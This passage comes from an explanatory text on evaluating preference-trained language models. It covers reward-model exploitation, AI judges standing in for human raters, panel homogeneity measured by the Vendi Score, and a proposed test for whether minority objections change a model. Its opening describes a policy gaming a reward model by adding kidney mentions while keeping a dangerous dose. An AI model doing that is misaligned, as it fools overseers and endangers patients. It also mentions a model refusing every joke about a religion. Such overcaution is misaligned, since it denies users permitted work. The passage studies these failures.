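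The policy can also exploit mistakes in the reward model that a test on existing answers misses. Suppose the reward model in Case A has learned to favour answers that mention kidneys. The policy might add "tell your doctor about any kidney problems" to every answer and leave the dangerous dose unchanged. To catch this, developers need to generate new answers from the policy and have nurses or kidney specialists check them. Testing the reward model as well helps to locate the problem. If the reward model fails, the labels or the fitting are probably at fault, and if only the policy fails, developers should look at the optimization.

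To show that training removed a view, developers also need to test the model from before preference training. OvertonBench tests only finished models, so developers can't tell from a low score whether a model lost the missing views or never expressed them. The comparison can also depend on the measure used. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that trained models tend to write longer answers that combine information the original model spread across several answers. Separate answers therefore become more alike, even though each may cover more views.

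### AI judges in place of a human panel

Since human panels are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict their participants' ratings on the political questions. They gave it what each person had written and that person's ratings of other models' answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the AI judge added little.

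The researchers also report a correlation of 0.88 between model rankings based on human ratings and those based on the judge's predictions. But they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so each ranking still used human ratings for the other seven. Comparing all eight published predictions with the eight human scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by the judge's scores but seventh by the human scores.

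Using several AI judges may not help much if they give similar judgments. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, measured how much variety a panel of models produces. They had 16 models from ten families write assessments of 15 invented psychotherapy cases, chosen because therapists can reasonably interpret the same case in different ways. Each model assessed each case 30 times.

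The researchers converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar each pair of texts was. They summarized the results with the Vendi Score:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of texts. With 16 texts, the score is 1 if all are identical and 16 if none has anything in common with another. It averaged 1.69 across the panel. Sixteen texts by the same model scored 1.43, so using 16 different models added only about a quarter of a "voice". That figure is a lower bound, because the single-model texts came from prompts that listed therapy methods in different orders, which added some variety.

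A score below 2 does not mean that the panel held fewer than two opinions. A panel with one complete dissenter can score lower than a panel with none. Sixteen texts that differed only in wording would score 1.76 if every pair had a similarity of 0.9, while 15 identical texts and one that had nothing in common with them would score 1.26. The score also did not rise on the cases designed to allow several interpretations, but nobody had independently checked that those cases did allow them.

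The models wrote assessments rather than judging answers, so applying the result to AI judges is an inference. Vega-Barbas and colleagues also cite more direct evidence that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. This similarity matters for rare views. If 3 percent of people would notice the danger in Case A, a random group of 16 people has a 39 percent chance of including at least one who would. Sixteen models with the same gap in their knowledge are no more likely to notice the danger than one.

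A model that disagrees with other models doesn't necessarily represent a human minority. GPT-4o produced the most unusual text in 67 percent of runs in an earlier panel of three models, but in only 20 percent of runs in the panel of 16. AI judges can help developers discard weak versions of a model early on, but developers need to ask nurses or members of a religious community whether the final version serves them.

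### A proposed test for uptake

None of the measures above can show uptake, because they compare verdicts or answers and don't record why anything changed. Suppose the developer in Case A investigates the nurses' objection and corrects the model so that it always calls the dose unsafe for kidney patients. If the annotators still split 97 to 3 in favour of the dose, the distance between their answers and the model's rises from 0.03 to 0.97, so a successful correction is scored as a serious failure.

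If a developer checks an objection, finds it mistaken and sends a reasoned reply, that counts as uptake, even though every score may stay the same. If a developer adds more of the minority's votes to the training data without reading their reasons, scores can improve without any uptake.

A test for uptake therefore has to follow individual objections. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

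1. **Log the objection.** Record the reason, the answer it concerns and the date. Someone outside the project compares a random sample of annotators' comments with the log to check that the developer hasn't left out inconvenient ones.
2. **Check the response.** Record whether the objection changed a label, rule or model, or received a reply. An independent reviewer decides whether each reply addresses the reason given.
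3. **Write the test prompts before retraining.** Include the original question in new words, related questions to which the same reason applies, and similar questions to which it doesn't.
4. **Train two versions.** Start from the same model and use the same data and settings, but include the change in only one version. Repeat the training several times, since chance can also cause differences.
5. **Compare the answers.** People with the relevant knowledge grade them without knowing which version wrote them.

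The related questions are important because a model can memorize one correction without learning the reason for it. The table shows three possible results for Case A, with invented figures for how often the model gives a kidney warning:

| Test questions | Without the change | Learned the reason | Memorized one correction | Warns about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drug, new wording | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
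| Other drugs that need the warning | 5% | 80% | 5% | 95% |
| Drugs that don't need it | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

In Case B, if the objection is that the punchline repeats an old slur, the related questions could invite new jokes that use it. The questions the objection doesn't apply to could ask for harmless jokes about the same religion or an explanation of the slur's history. A model that refuses all of these has learned to avoid the subject, which the 20 didn't ask for.

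Training a separate version of the model for every objection would cost too much. A developer with 200 accepted changes could instead train two versions and randomly assign each change to one of them. Each version would then serve as the comparison for the changes it lacks. Changes that rest on the same reason would have to stay together, or both versions might learn that reason. Using a smaller model would cut costs further, but the results might not carry over to the full-sized one.

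Retraining tests only the changes that a developer accepts. For rejected objections, the evidence is the reply and the reviewer's judgment of it. The procedure also can't settle whether a change was right, though in Case A a dosing reference can. In Case B, the test can show that the model has stopped repeating the slur, but people still have to decide which jokes about religion it should tell.
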